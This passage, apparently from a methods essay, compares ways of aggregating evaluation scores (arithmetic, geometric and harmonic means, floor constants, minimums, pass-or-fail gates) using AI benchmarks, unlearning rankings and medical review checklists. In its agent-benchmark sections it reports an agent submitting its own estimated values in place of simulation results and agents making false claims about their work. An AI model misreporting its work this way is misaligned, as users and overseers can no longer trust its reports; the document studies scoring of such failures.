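
The 58 percent that Fourati used for GPT-5 comes from an earlier version of the paper. Both totals are now dated. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. The following month, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the much newer GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests and noted that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

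The scores show that the arithmetic mean is most useful for tracking progress. The 30-point gain can be broken down by ability, with 13 points coming from mathematics and reasoning. Without a floor constant, the geometric and harmonic means would give both models zero, hiding two years of improvement from anyone who saw only the totals.

The sum is harder to defend as a definition of general intelligence. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system that scores 90 percent on speed earns 9 points towards AGI even if it cannot retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is an argument for a rule closer to the minimum. They concede that their total "could be misleading" and recommend publishing the profile with it.

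They also describe their weights as one reasonable choice among many. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly says that in this approach the psychological theory fixes the list of abilities, but the evaluator chooses the weights and the aggregation rule and needs to disclose them.

### Weighted sums that rate benchmarks

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted sum of three properties to rate 158 benchmarks drawn from the technical reports of 117 models. Discrimination is how clearly a benchmark separates models, and anti-saturation is how much room remains before models reach the top score. Impact depends on how many models report a result on it, with more capable models counting for more.

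The weights come from a method called CRITIC, which looks at how much the candidates differ on each criterion and how little that criterion overlaps with the others. In its usual form, CRITIC calculates an amount of information for each criterion j:

C_j = σ_j Σ_k (1 - r_jk)

Here σ_j is the standard deviation of the scores on criterion j, and r_jk is its correlation with criterion k. Each criterion's weight is its share of the total C. The reasoning is that a criterion on which all candidates score alike cannot help to choose between them, and one that duplicates another adds little. Zhu and colleagues obtained weights of 32.6 percent for discrimination, 35.7 percent for anti-saturation and 31.6 percent for impact.

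CRITIC weighting is described as objective, but it assumes that a check matters more when its scores vary more and agree less with those of other checks. Suppose two sound validity checks correlate at 0.8, and a third returns random numbers with the same spread. The weights are in the ratio 1.2 to 1.2 to 2, so the random check gets 45 percent of the total and each sound check gets 27 percent. CRITIC gives less weight to checks that agree, although validity researchers normally welcome agreement as convergent evidence.

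The method does little harm here because the weights are nearly equal. Zhu and colleagues give full component scores for a sample of ten benchmarks. Weighting the three properties equally would change each total by at most 0.015, and the only change in ranking would be a swap between SimpleQA and BrowseComp, which they rank third and fourth.

A more serious effect of adding the scores is that high scores can offset a low one. AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, scores only 0.12 for anti-saturation because models have nearly mastered it. It still ranks 16th of 158 because it separates the models tested so far and 61 of them report a result. A laboratory choosing a test for next year's models needs room for higher scores, and a test's popularity doesn't make up for the lack of it.

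*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a weighted sum, combining three metrics for each of 15 benchmarks. The metrics are how closely a benchmark's ranking of models matches the rankings from similar benchmarks, how far apart it puts the models, and how rarely a small model solves an item that a larger model from the same family fails. The published totals fit weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, respectively, with the first metric rescaled from its range of -1 to 1.

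The science benchmark ARC scores 0.11 on the second metric, the lowest of the 15. Qian and colleagues say that anything below 0.2 offers minimal discrimination. Yet ARC's total of 0.65 is the fourth highest, partly because it has the highest score on the third metric, 0.87.

### A proof that averages can mask a failure

Lonkar (2026) proves in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that no choice of positive weights in an arithmetic mean rules out this kind of result. The paper concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, where misreading a letter in a paragraph matters far less than misreading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00.

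A weighted arithmetic mean can rank a system that fails completely on a critical criterion above one that does not. Suppose there are two or more criteria, each scored from 0 to 1, with positive weights that add up to 1, and the critical criterion has weight w. System A scores 0 on the critical criterion and 1 on all the others, so its total is 1 - w. System B scores b on every criterion, so its total is b. System A ranks above system B whenever 0 < b < 1 - w.

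With three equal weights, A gets 0.67 and beats a system that scores 0.65 on every check. With ten equal weights, as in the AGI score, A gets 0.90 and beats a system that scores 0.89 on every check. Hendrycks and colleagues use this same case to show that their total could mislead, because a model that scored 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

A large enough weight on the critical criterion can prevent this. Suppose 0.6 counts as adequate. If w is at least 0.4, System A's total is at most 0.6, so it can never outrank a system that is adequate on everything. But at most two criteria can have a weight of 0.4 or more, so with three critical checks, at least one will have too little weight to prevent this.

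Defenders of the arithmetic mean can answer that other averages have a similar weakness. This proof doesn't apply to the geometric and harmonic means only because the failing score is exactly zero. If a measure scores 0.1 on one check and 1 on the other ninety-nine, its harmonic mean is 0.92, which is still higher than that of a measure that scores 0.9 on all hundred.

It is better to use the average only to rank systems that have already met every critical requirement, as Lonkar argues for composite scores. The proposed rule requires a minimum total and sets a separate maximum error rate for each critical item, such as amounts, account identifiers and plus or minus signs.

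Suppose an auditor again requires each unlearning metric to score at least 0.5 on every check. Five metrics pass, and the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means all rank them in the same order. Truth Ratio, whose rank depended heavily on the rule, does not pass. With the worst profiles removed, the arithmetic mean works as well here as the other two and is simpler, though the auditor still has to justify the 0.5 threshold.

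Dawes's defence of sums also fits this division of labour. Critics told him that correlation was the wrong test because it ignores the consequences of each wrong decision. He replied that most social choices are comparative, and that a graduate school with a fixed number of places needs a good ranking to choose the best applicants. An evaluator choosing one of 12 metrics is in much the same position. But an auditor deciding whether a model has really forgotten someone's private data needs more than a ranking, because even the best of the 12 may be too unreliable for that decision.

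## The case for the harmonic and geometric means

An evaluator who uses a harmonic or geometric mean usually wants a high total to require adequate results on every component, but also wants every component to count. An arithmetic mean can be high even when one component is poor, and a minimum ignores everything except the lowest score. For example, the score sets (0.6, 0.6, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.9, 0.9) have the same minimum, but their harmonic means are 0.68 and 0.77, and their geometric means are 0.69 and 0.79.

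Sometimes one of these means is the correct calculation. If a system processes 1,000 documents at 100 an hour and another 1,000 at 25 an hour, the job takes 50 hours, so the overall speed is 40 documents an hour, which is the harmonic mean of the two speeds. The geometric mean suits chains of independent steps. A process whose three steps succeed 90, 90 and 30 percent of the time finishes 24 percent of its runs, while one with 65 percent at every step finishes 27 percent. The geometric mean correctly ranks the second process higher, while the arithmetic mean ranks it lower.

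Validity scores are not speeds or chances of success, so the calculations that work for those don't settle how to combine Truth Ratio's relearning score of 0.43 with a faithfulness score of 0.95. The case for a harmonic or geometric mean then rests on a judgement that a further loss matters more when a score is already low. The best-known defence of that judgement comes from research on search engines.

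### Precision, recall and the F-measure

Recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of found documents that are relevant. A search engine can get perfect recall by returning everything, but if one document in a thousand is relevant, its precision is 0.001. The arithmetic mean of the two is 0.50, which looks respectable, but the harmonic mean is 0.002.

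The computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen proposed a measure of this kind in his textbook *Information Retrieval* (1979). In the form now common, with P for precision and R for recall, it is:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1, the F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, usually called F1. Van Rijsbergen first used measurement theory to work out what conditions a user's preferences between precision and recall must meet for one number to represent them. He then assumed diminishing returns, so that a gain in precision is worth less when precision is already high. The user sets β to the ratio of recall to precision at which a small gain in one would offset an equal loss in the other.

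Requiring diminishing returns rules out the arithmetic mean but not the geometric mean. The harmonic mean is favoured here because it has a simple interpretation. The quantity 1 - F1 equals the number of errors (relevant documents missed plus irrelevant ones returned) divided by the sum of the sizes of the relevant and returned sets. This advantage doesn't carry over to faithfulness and relearning scores, which have no such interpretation.

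David Hand and Peter Christen (2018) objected to the F-measure in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating record linkage algorithms*. Record linkage means finding entries in different databases that refer to the same person. Hand and Christen showed that F1 is also a weighted arithmetic mean of recall and precision, with weights that depend on how many pairs the method reports as matches. Suppose there are 100 true matches. One method reports 50 pairs, all correct, and another reports 200, of which 100 are correct. Both have an F1 of 0.67, but recall has a weight of 2/3 for the first method and 1/3 for the second. They argued that the relative importance of precision and recall should depend on the problem, not on the method under test.

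Any harmonic mean can be rewritten in the same way, with each score weighted in proportion to its reciprocal. A defender can answer that the weights are meant to shift, because that makes a weak score count for more. This is a good answer if the components are jointly necessary, but a poor one if each kind of error has a known cost. If a missed match costs a hospital ten times as much as a false one, for example, the hospital should add up the costs instead.

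F1 also depends on how common the target is. A detector that responds to 80 percent of the relevant texts and 5 percent of the others has an F1 of 0.86 if half the texts are relevant, and 0.24 if one in a hundred is. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used F1 to score candidate labels for the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are tools that split a language model's internal activity into many separate features. They chose F1 because a feature with high recall but low precision for the label "baseball" may respond to sport in general, and one with high precision but low recall may respond to only part of baseball. To correct for differences in how common the targets were, they rescaled the false positives as if every label were equally rare.

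### AxBench and steered text

Steering a language model means changing its internal activity while it writes, to push the text towards a chosen concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two of Google's Gemma models, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. A judge model gives each text three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it includes the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. Wu and colleagues combine these using the harmonic mean because it heavily penalises a poor result on any of the three.

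The next table compares the two means for four kinds of text that steering might produce.

| Text | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Arithmetic | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, concept missing | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Jumble of words about the concept and the question | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Strong concept, loosely related and awkward answer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Good answer, concept included awkwardly | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |

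A sum would give the jumble as much credit as the third text, which does the job, though badly. It would also give 1.33 to a steering method that has no effect. The jumble could get high marks because the judge assesses each quality separately. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) includes the judge prompts for the same three scores. Under these prompts, the judge rates the concept and the topic without regard to grammar or coherence. The paper also reports that one model, steered too strongly towards hair, wrote little except the word "hair".

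The choice of mean can affect which texts are generated, as well as how they are scored. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one with the best overall score on five instructions, and tested it on five others. Stronger steering consistently made the answers less relevant to the instruction. With an arithmetic mean, they could have ended up choosing a strength too low to have any effect. The harmonic mean favours a strength at which all three scores are above zero.

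Prompting had the highest average score, 0.89 across models and layers. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, got 0.54, and SAEs got 0.17. On this three-point scale, the harmonic mean for one text is either 0 or between 1 and 2. If 0.17 is an average over texts, only about 8 to 17 percent of the SAE texts scored above 0. Most of the harmonic mean's effect here comes from giving a text 0 overall if any of its scores is 0. The geometric mean does the same, so the choice between the two would matter little.

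### Which average comes first

A benchmark has many outputs, so the evaluator must also decide whether to average over them before or after combining the components. Suppose half the outputs score 2/0/2 and half score 0/2/2. Each output has a harmonic mean of 0, so the average over outputs is 0. If the evaluator averages each component first, the results are 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2. With the arithmetic mean, both orders give 1.33.

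Averaging each check's scores across outputs and then taking the harmonic mean never gives a lower result than taking each output's harmonic mean and then averaging, because the harmonic mean is a concave function. The two orders agree when all the outputs have the same proportions between their scores, and they differ most when outputs fail different checks.

Papers that report AxBench scores differ in when they take the harmonic mean. Jørgensen and Hansen take it for each text and then average the results. Arad and colleagues average each score over five texts per concept and then take the harmonic mean. They compare their results with those of Wu and colleagues, who seem, from their description, to take the harmonic mean for each text. On two layers of the larger Gemma model, SAEs scored 0.293 and 0.387 in Arad and colleagues' basic setup, against 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. Arad and colleagues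 suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the gap. The order of averaging may also contribute, since averaging first tends to raise scores.

This affects the paper's main result, that SAEs steer two to three times better when researchers choose features by their effect on the model's output. With the strictest selection, SAEs scored 0.546 and 0.470, about three times the AxBench figures but only 1.9 and 1.2 times the scores from the paper's own basic setup. The second comparison is better evidence of the selection's effect because it keeps the judge and the formula the same.

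Both orders seem to appear in a single table in *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), which steers models towards broad concepts such as animals. *MAXBENCH* adds a fourth score for diversity, which it compares to recall, because a method that only produces dogs has not captured "animals". One method, DiffMean-r1, has a harmonic mean of 0.41 on the three AxBench scores and 1.04 on all four. Adding a fourth score cannot raise a harmonic mean that much, since even a perfect diversity score of 2 would raise 0.41 only to about 0.51. The figures make sense if the three-part score is an average over texts and the four-part score is a harmonic mean of averages. There is a good reason to do it this way, since diversity is a property of a set of texts, not of a single text. But readers can't compare the two columns to see how diversity changes the score.

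Whether to take the harmonic mean before or after averaging depends on whether the strengths must occur together. A user who asks for an answer about bridges needs a single text that is fluent, relevant and about bridges, so the harmonic mean should come first. The same applies to an auditor who tests a metric on several datasets. If the metric is faithful on some and robust on others, averaging first would hide that it is never both on the same dataset.

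### The ranking of unlearning methods

After testing the metrics, Dorna and colleagues used them to rank eight unlearning methods by the harmonic mean of forgetting (which they call memorisation), privacy and utility. The forgetting score is high when the knowledge metrics find little trace of the facts to be forgotten. The privacy score measures how closely the results of four membership inference attacks match those for a reference model trained without those facts. The arithmetic means in the table are recalculated from the rounded scores.

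| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
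| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 |

GradDiff trains a model to do worse on the facts it should forget while preserving its performance on the rest. It ranks last by harmonic mean but would rank second by arithmetic mean. The low rank seems right, because GradDiff's model behaves so unlike one that never saw the facts that an attacker could tell something had been removed. The size of the penalty is harder to defend, because the privacy score is itself a harmonic mean of scores on four attacks. A score of 0.0008 on one attack would produce a privacy score of 0.003, even with perfect scores on the other three.

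The reference model is the target for unlearning, yet it scores only 0.58. Its forgetting score is 0.31 because a model that has never seen the facts can still guess some words of an answer or prefer a true statement to a false one. On these metrics, 0.31 is therefore the score to expect from a model that doesn't know the facts. GradDiff's 0.97 is a sign of damage, but the formula counts it as three times as good as the reference model's 0.31.

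No aggregation rule can fix a component that rewards the wrong behavior. One simple correction is to replace a model's forgetting score x with the smaller of x/0.31 and 0.31/x, so that a model matching the reference model's score of 0.31 gets 1. The reference model's harmonic mean then rises to almost 1. SimNPO gets 0.83, UNDIAL 0.66 and RMU 0.58, so UNDIAL and RMU swap places. GradDiff is last by both means, with an arithmetic mean of 0.37, and the two means agree on the top three. Correcting this one component removes most of the disagreement that seemed to come from the choice of mean.

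Dorna and colleagues also rank the methods without the privacy score, using the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility alone. GradDiff then comes first with 0.87, and SimNPO falls to sixth. The table gives 0.58 for the reference model, apparently carried over from the three-part ranking, but the harmonic mean of its two scores is 0.47, which is below six of the eight methods. The researchers used the same two-part mean to choose every method's settings, because a developer would not normally have a reference model from which to calculate privacy. This may have favoured settings that forget too much. A harmonic mean penalises imbalance between the scores it includes, but it does not penalise failure on a requirement that was left out.

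### Zeros and floor constants

Many evaluators use a floor constant so that one zero does not reduce the total to zero. Fourati describes the floor of one millionth as a minimal detectable competence or a noise floor. An appendix applies it to the parts of each ability in the AGI scores. GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five areas of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture. Its arithmetic mean is 80 percent, and its geometric mean, with the floor replacing the zero, is 6.3 percent.

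That 6.3 percent is the fifth root of the floor, one millionth. A floor of one thousandth would give 25 percent. Because the result depends on this arbitrary constant, we can learn almost nothing about GPT-4 from it except that one score in five was zero.

With one zero among n scores, the geometric mean is proportional to the nth root of the floor that replaces the zero. For the ten AGI abilities, making the floor a thousand times larger nearly doubles the result, taking GPT-5 from 16 to 31 percent. Programmers often use 10^-9, 10^-10 or 10^-12 to avoid dividing by zero, and with those floors GPT-5 would score 8, 6 and 4 percent. The result also depends on the units. Fourati defines the scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where a floor of one millionth would give 10 percent, but the published 16 percent fits a floor applied to scores between 0 and 1.

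A much larger floor has different problems. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,526 tasks that involve building, editing or repairing web pages. A judge scores each page against a checklist, and the harmonic mean combines the item scores so that a page that fails completely on some criteria cannot do well overall. To keep a single zero from making the whole task score zero, Lei and colleagues count each zero as one point, which is 0.1 on a ten-point item but 0.5 on a two-point item.

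Suppose a page gets full marks on nine items and zero on the tenth, and the zero is counted as one point. The harmonic mean is then 0.53 if the failed item was worth ten points, 0.71 if it was worth five and 0.91 if it was worth two. The 0.91 is higher than the arithmetic mean of the original scores, which is 0.90. On a one-point item, a zero would count as full marks. A page that earned one point on an item also gets the same score as a page that earned none.

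Lei and colleagues handle the worst failures separately. A generated site that doesn't build gets zero for function and appearance, with no floor. The overall result is the arithmetic mean of nine dimension scores, so these zeros lower it without making it zero.

Scores just above zero need no floor but cause a similar problem. Fourati also compares models on 17 benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an arithmetic mean of 55 percent but a harmonic mean of 6.7 percent, largely because it scores 0.5 percent on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems. If it had scored 1 percent there, its harmonic mean would have been 11 percent, nearly two thirds higher.

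### Averaging over all the means

Fourati's main proposal avoids choosing a single mean. The coherence measure calculates the power mean M_p for every p from -1 (the harmonic mean) to 1 (the arithmetic mean) and averages the results:

coherence = ½ ∫ M_p dp, for p from -1 to 1

If a model scores the same on everything, M_p is the same at every p, so its coherence equals its arithmetic mean. If its scores are uneven, M_p falls as p falls, and its coherence is lower than its arithmetic mean. GPT-4 has an arithmetic mean of 27 percent and a coherence of 7 percent, and GPT-5 has 58 and 24. Fourati argues that the strict means hide real progress, that the arithmetic mean exaggerates it, and that the average of M_p over the range of p is more informative than either.

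It is more stable than the geometric mean. The next table shows GPT-5's totals under different floors, applied to scores between 0 and 1. Working memory is set at 50 percent, as the 58 percent total implies.

| Floor constant | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 10^-6 | 0% | 16% | 24% |
| 10^-3 | 1% | 31% | 29% |
| 10^-2 | 9% | 39% | 36% |

Very small floors hardly affect coherence, because when p is above zero, a score of zero does not force the mean to zero. For the same reason, nearly all of GPT-5's coherence comes from the upper half of the range. M_p averages about 46 percent for p between 0 and 1 and is close to zero for most of the lower half, so the overall average is about half that. The result therefore depends on the endpoints of the range. Averaging from 0 to 1 would give 46 percent, and from -2 to 1 would give 16 percent.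 Fourati chose -1 to 1 as a moderate range that penalises imbalance without collapsing. That is reasonable, but averaging over a range replaces the choice of p with a choice of two endpoints.

In support of the measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24 percent is closer than its arithmetic mean of 58 percent to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 percent. GPT-4's 7 percent is similarly close to its 6 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence, because a model's score depends on how hard the designers made the test, and scores on an easier set of puzzles would have matched the arithmetic mean instead. It would be better to test whether coherence predicts how models rank on new work that needs several abilities at once, but two models are far too few for that.

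Fourati also simulates a future model identical to GPT-5 except that its long-term memory storage has risen from 0 to 30 percent. The arithmetic mean rises from 58 to 61, while coherence rises from 24 to about 55. Fourati takes such a jump as a sign that modest progress on the weakest ability can greatly improve the whole, which is plausible for memory. But according to the table, the first percentage point alone would raise coherence to 36, more than a third of the gain, even though an assistant that stores new memories at 1 percent of an adult's level would be almost as forgetful as before.

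## The case for the minimum and for pass-or-fail gates

If a conclusion depends on several conditions, strong evidence for one cannot replace evidence for another. For example, an unlearning metric that gives stable readings is still no help if it can't detect the data. This is the argument for scoring a measure by its weakest check, or for rejecting it when it fails an essential one.

Crooks, Kane and Cohen (1996) developed the argument in *Threats to the Valid Use of Assessments*, which describes an educational assessment as a chain with eight links: administering the tasks, scoring them, combining the scores, generalising to similar tasks, extrapolating to the wider set of tasks that matter, judging the student's performance, deciding what to do, and the effects of that decision. A test with almost perfect scoring can still lead to bad decisions if its tasks don't resemble the work that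 students will go on to do. Kane (2013) repeated the point, writing that strong evidence for one part of a validity argument does not make up for weakness in another.

Probability theory gives a precise version. The chance that several conditions all hold is never higher than the chance of the least likely one:

P(A_1 and A_2 and ... and A_n) ≤ min P(A_i)

The chance that several conditions all hold is never higher than the chance of the least likely one, and it can be much lower. If ten independent conditions each have a 0.9 chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is only about 0.35. So when every condition is necessary, the minimum is the most optimistic summary the probabilities allow, although people usually think of it as the harshest. The inequality doesn't transfer directly to validity scores, because a faithfulness score of 0.9 is not a 90 percent chance that the metric is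 faithful. But it does show why a high score on one check shouldn't offset a low score on another.

The argument also assumes that each check tests a separate necessary condition, but sometimes two checks are alternative evidence for the same condition. For example, a researcher might compare a model's labels with human labels and with the output of an off-the-shelf tool that nobody has validated for the job. If the tool is poor, low agreement with it is weak evidence about the model, yet under the minimum the worse comparison would decide the result. It would be better to weigh the two comparisons together first, then take the minimum across conditions.

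### "Worst score counts" in health research

Medical researchers already use rules of this kind. COSMIN is a set of standards for reviewing questionnaires that patients fill in about their own health. *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0* (Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee, 2024) is its updated guideline. Reviewers judge each study of a questionnaire with a risk-of-bias checklist. *Structural Validity, Reliability, Measurement Invariance, and Construct Validity* (Verdoodt, Reijnders and colleagues, 2025) reprints version 3 of the checklist, dated August 2024. The checklist has ten boxes, on topics such as content validity and reliability, each with several standards. Reviewers rate a study on each standard as very good, adequate, doubtful or inadequate. They can then use the lowest rating in a box as the rating for the whole box, a method named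 "worst score counts" in the instructions.

*Can the different versions of the Shirom-Melamed Burnout Measure be used*, a review of a burnout questionnaire, gives the example of a study of internal consistency with three ratings of very good, one of adequate and one of doubtful. The study's overall rating is doubtful, because the lowest rating counts. With the ratings numbered from 1 to 4, the average would be 3.4, which is above adequate (3). According to *Measurement properties of the Activities-specific Balance Confidence (ABC) scale in community-dwelling adults*, the rule is meant to stop reviewers from overlooking weaknesses in a study's methods.

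The minimum also suits verbal ratings because it only requires that the ratings have an order. To calculate 3.4, we had to assume that the step from doubtful to adequate is as large as the step from adequate to very good. The minimum doesn't require that assumption, but it does require that "doubtful" on one standard is about as bad as "doubtful" on another.

COSMIN is only a partial precedent for combining validity checks. Reviewers take the lowest rating only within a box, so a poor reliability study does not lower the rating for structural validity. The rating also describes the study rather than the questionnaire. A bad study may test a good questionnaire, so reviewers separately rate the study's results as sufficient, insufficient or indeterminate.

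The checklist also limits how far some flaws can lower the rating. In an interview study to develop a questionnaire, untrained and inexperienced interviewers can lower the rating only to doubtful, since that standard has no "inadequate" option. Failing to record the interviews or take notes lowers it to inadequate. COSMIN has no explicit weights, but its choice of response options partly has the same effect.

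Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, uses a tool called RoB 2 to assess randomised trials. Under the rules that Sterne and colleagues published in 2019, reviewers rate a trial's result as low risk of bias, some concerns or high risk in each of five domains, such as randomisation and missing data. A result is at low risk overall only if it is at low risk in every domain, and one high-risk domain makes it high-risk overall. Reviewers can also rate a result as high-risk overall when several domains raise some concerns that together substantially lower confidence in it. This makes RoB 2 stricter than a minimum and fits the probability argument, since several small doubts can add up to a large one. Reviewers judge each result separately, so a trial might have a low risk of bias for deaths but a high risk for pain if patients knew which treatment they were getting when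 they rated their pain.

### Gates in tests of AI agents

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It has 1,490 tasks that experts took from their own professional work. Its most common scoring method is "gate-and-score". A program first checks a precondition, such as whether a cutting tool's path avoids collisions. If the check fails, the agent gets zero for the task. Otherwise the program gives a graded score for quality, such as how closely the finished surface matches the design.

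This makes sense for a collision, because nobody can use a precise toolpath that breaks the machine. Two of the published examples are less convincing. In one, an agent had to turn an orchestral recording into a printed score, a MIDI file and a screenshot of the notation software. Sun and colleagues could confirm only the MIDI file, so the agent got zero and nobody assessed the music. The missing printed score might justify the zero, but the agent would also have got zero if only the screenshot had been missing, even though the customer wants the music.

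In the other example, an agent had to simulate the moulding of a plastic part and report pressures, forces and times. The gate rejected only results files that were missing, malformed or empty. The agent submitted a file in which some values were its own estimates rather than simulation results, and it scored 0.476. An engineer would probably prefer a missing file to invented values. A gate can easily check whether a file exists, but the most important failure may be harder to detect.

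Sun and colleagues also report how many tasks each agent passed with full marks, which in effect makes every check a gate. On the 38 hardest tasks, the coding agents Codex with GPT-5.5 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a full-pass rate of zero, although their mean scores were 11.2 and 0.9 percent respectively. The pass rate hides that difference. It may still be all that matters to someone who wants finished work, but seeing early progress requires the graded scores.

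A gate can also apply to a whole system. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models with 12 metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They average the first three groups into an overall reliability score. They exclude safety from that score and treat it as a hard constraint, because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent.

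One argument for minimums and pass-or-fail gates is that an average may barely change when an agent does serious harm. Suppose two agents each score 0.7 for consistency, robustness and predictability, but one is perfectly safe and the other does serious harm in 1 percent of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety by multiplying the violation rate by the average severity and subtracting the result from 1, with severity set at 0.25 for minor, 0.5 for medium and 1 for serious harm. The safe agent therefore scores 1 for safety and the dangerous one 0.99. Averaged across all four groups, their scores would be 0.7750 and 0.7725.

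The same formula is a problem even when safety is scored on its own. An agent that commits minor violations in 4 percent of tasks also scores 0.99, so a gate on this score could not distinguish it from the dangerous one. Rabanser and colleagues also report a separate severity score, which is 0.75 for the agent with minor violations and 0 for the dangerous one. A gate would work better on the rate of serious violations than on the combined safety score.

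They propose to treat "any deterioration" in the safety metrics as a hard constraint, but this would be difficult to apply literally. If an old and a new version of an agent both commit violations in 1 percent of tasks, and an evaluator tests each on 200 tasks, the new version will show more violations about 40 percent of the time by chance.

### Several rules in one benchmark

An evaluator can use both the minimum and averages in the same calculation. *VAHBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses different rules at different levels to score agents that turn a written brief into a short drama series of three to six episodes.

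| What they combine | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One check's scores across episodes | Minimum | Good episodes shouldn't hide a bad one |
| Checks of the agent's claims about its work (honesty) | Minimum | True claims shouldn't dilute a false one |
| Checks within one dimension of quality | Arithmetic mean | A dimension shouldn't gain weight by having more checks |
| Honesty and the share of production tasks completed (process) | Arithmetic mean | A false claim shouldn't erase the record of completed work |
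| Three dimensions of quality | Geometric mean | Imbalance should lower the result, but every dimension should count |
| Completeness with quality and process | Multiplication | Good quality shouldn't make up for missing video |

The last step, with completeness C, quality Q and process P all between 0 and 1, is:

S = 100 × C × Q^(3/4) × P^(1/4)

The total can never exceed 100 times completeness (C), so an agent that delivers a tenth of the video gets at most 10 points. Completeness therefore acts as a proportional cap with no pass mark, although Zhang and colleagues call it a gate. If C is 0.1 and the quality and process terms multiply to 0.8, the total is 8 points. The arithmetic mean of 0.1 and 0.8 would give 45 points, and the geometric mean would give 28.

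The cap has a large effect on the results. Codex had an average quality of 0.62, compared with 0.51 for Claude Code, a similar agent from Anthropic. But Codex's completeness was only 0.14, compared with 0.81 for Claude Code, and its average total was 8 points, compared with 48. Ranking Claude Code higher seems right, because Codex's few good scenes do not amount to a series.

Zhang and colleagues rejected the minimum as a way to combine the three dimensions of quality because it ignores improvement in every dimension except the worst. They also rejected the arithmetic mean because it can hide a severe weakness.

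A strict rule can become lenient once other rules act on its result. Suppose an agent completes all its production tasks but makes one false claim about them. The minimum sets its honesty score to 0, but the arithmetic mean raises its process score to 0.5, and the exponent of 1/4 turns this into a factor of 0.84, so the false claim lowers the total by only 16 percent. Zhang and colleagues keep a separate honesty flag, which is a better guide than the total for anyone who needs to trust an agent's reports.

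Taking the worst episode is stricter for longer series. If episode scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the worst of three episodes averages 0.72 and the worst of six averages 0.67. This is fair to a viewer, who does see a worse episode in the longer series. But the score can be lower on a longer brief even if the agent's typical episode is no worse.

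### Lost improvements and movable zeros

The minimum depends only on the lowest score, so it can produce ties. Among the 12 unlearning metrics, Paraphrased ROUGE and Jailbreak ROUGE both have a minimum of 0.45, although Paraphrased ROUGE is better on the other two checks. An evaluator can break such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest. This rule, called leximin, puts Paraphrased ROUGE ahead. However, it gives a ranking rather than a number, and even a tiny difference in the lowest score still outweighs any difference in the others.

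A second weakness is that the lowest score depends on where each scale starts. Random guessing gives a faithfulness score of 0.5, so a researcher could reasonably rescale faithfulness to make guessing 0 and perfect separation 1. Paraphrased Probability's faithfulness would then fall from 0.71 to 0.42 and become its lowest score. Although the metric itself would be unchanged, its rank by minimum would drop from joint second of the 12 metrics to about eleventh, next to Truth Ratio. Its rank by arithmetic mean would drop only from fourth to about fifth.

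Cut-offs have a similar effect when the scores are categories. In the COSMIN checklist, a survey to develop a questionnaire is rated doubtful on sample size if it has 30 patients and inadequate if it has 29. If the study is rated very good on every other standard, that one-patient difference changes its overall rating from doubtful to inadequate. An average would reduce the effect, because sample size would be only one standard among several.

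### Noise in the lowest reading

As the number of checks grows, measurement error lowers the minimum further and makes a sound measure more likely to fail a gate. Suppose a measure's true score is 0.8 on every check, and each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The table shows the average lowest reading and the chance that the measure passes a gate of 0.7 on every check.

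| Number of checks | Average lowest reading | Chance of passing every gate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 79% |
| 100 | 0.67 | 10% |

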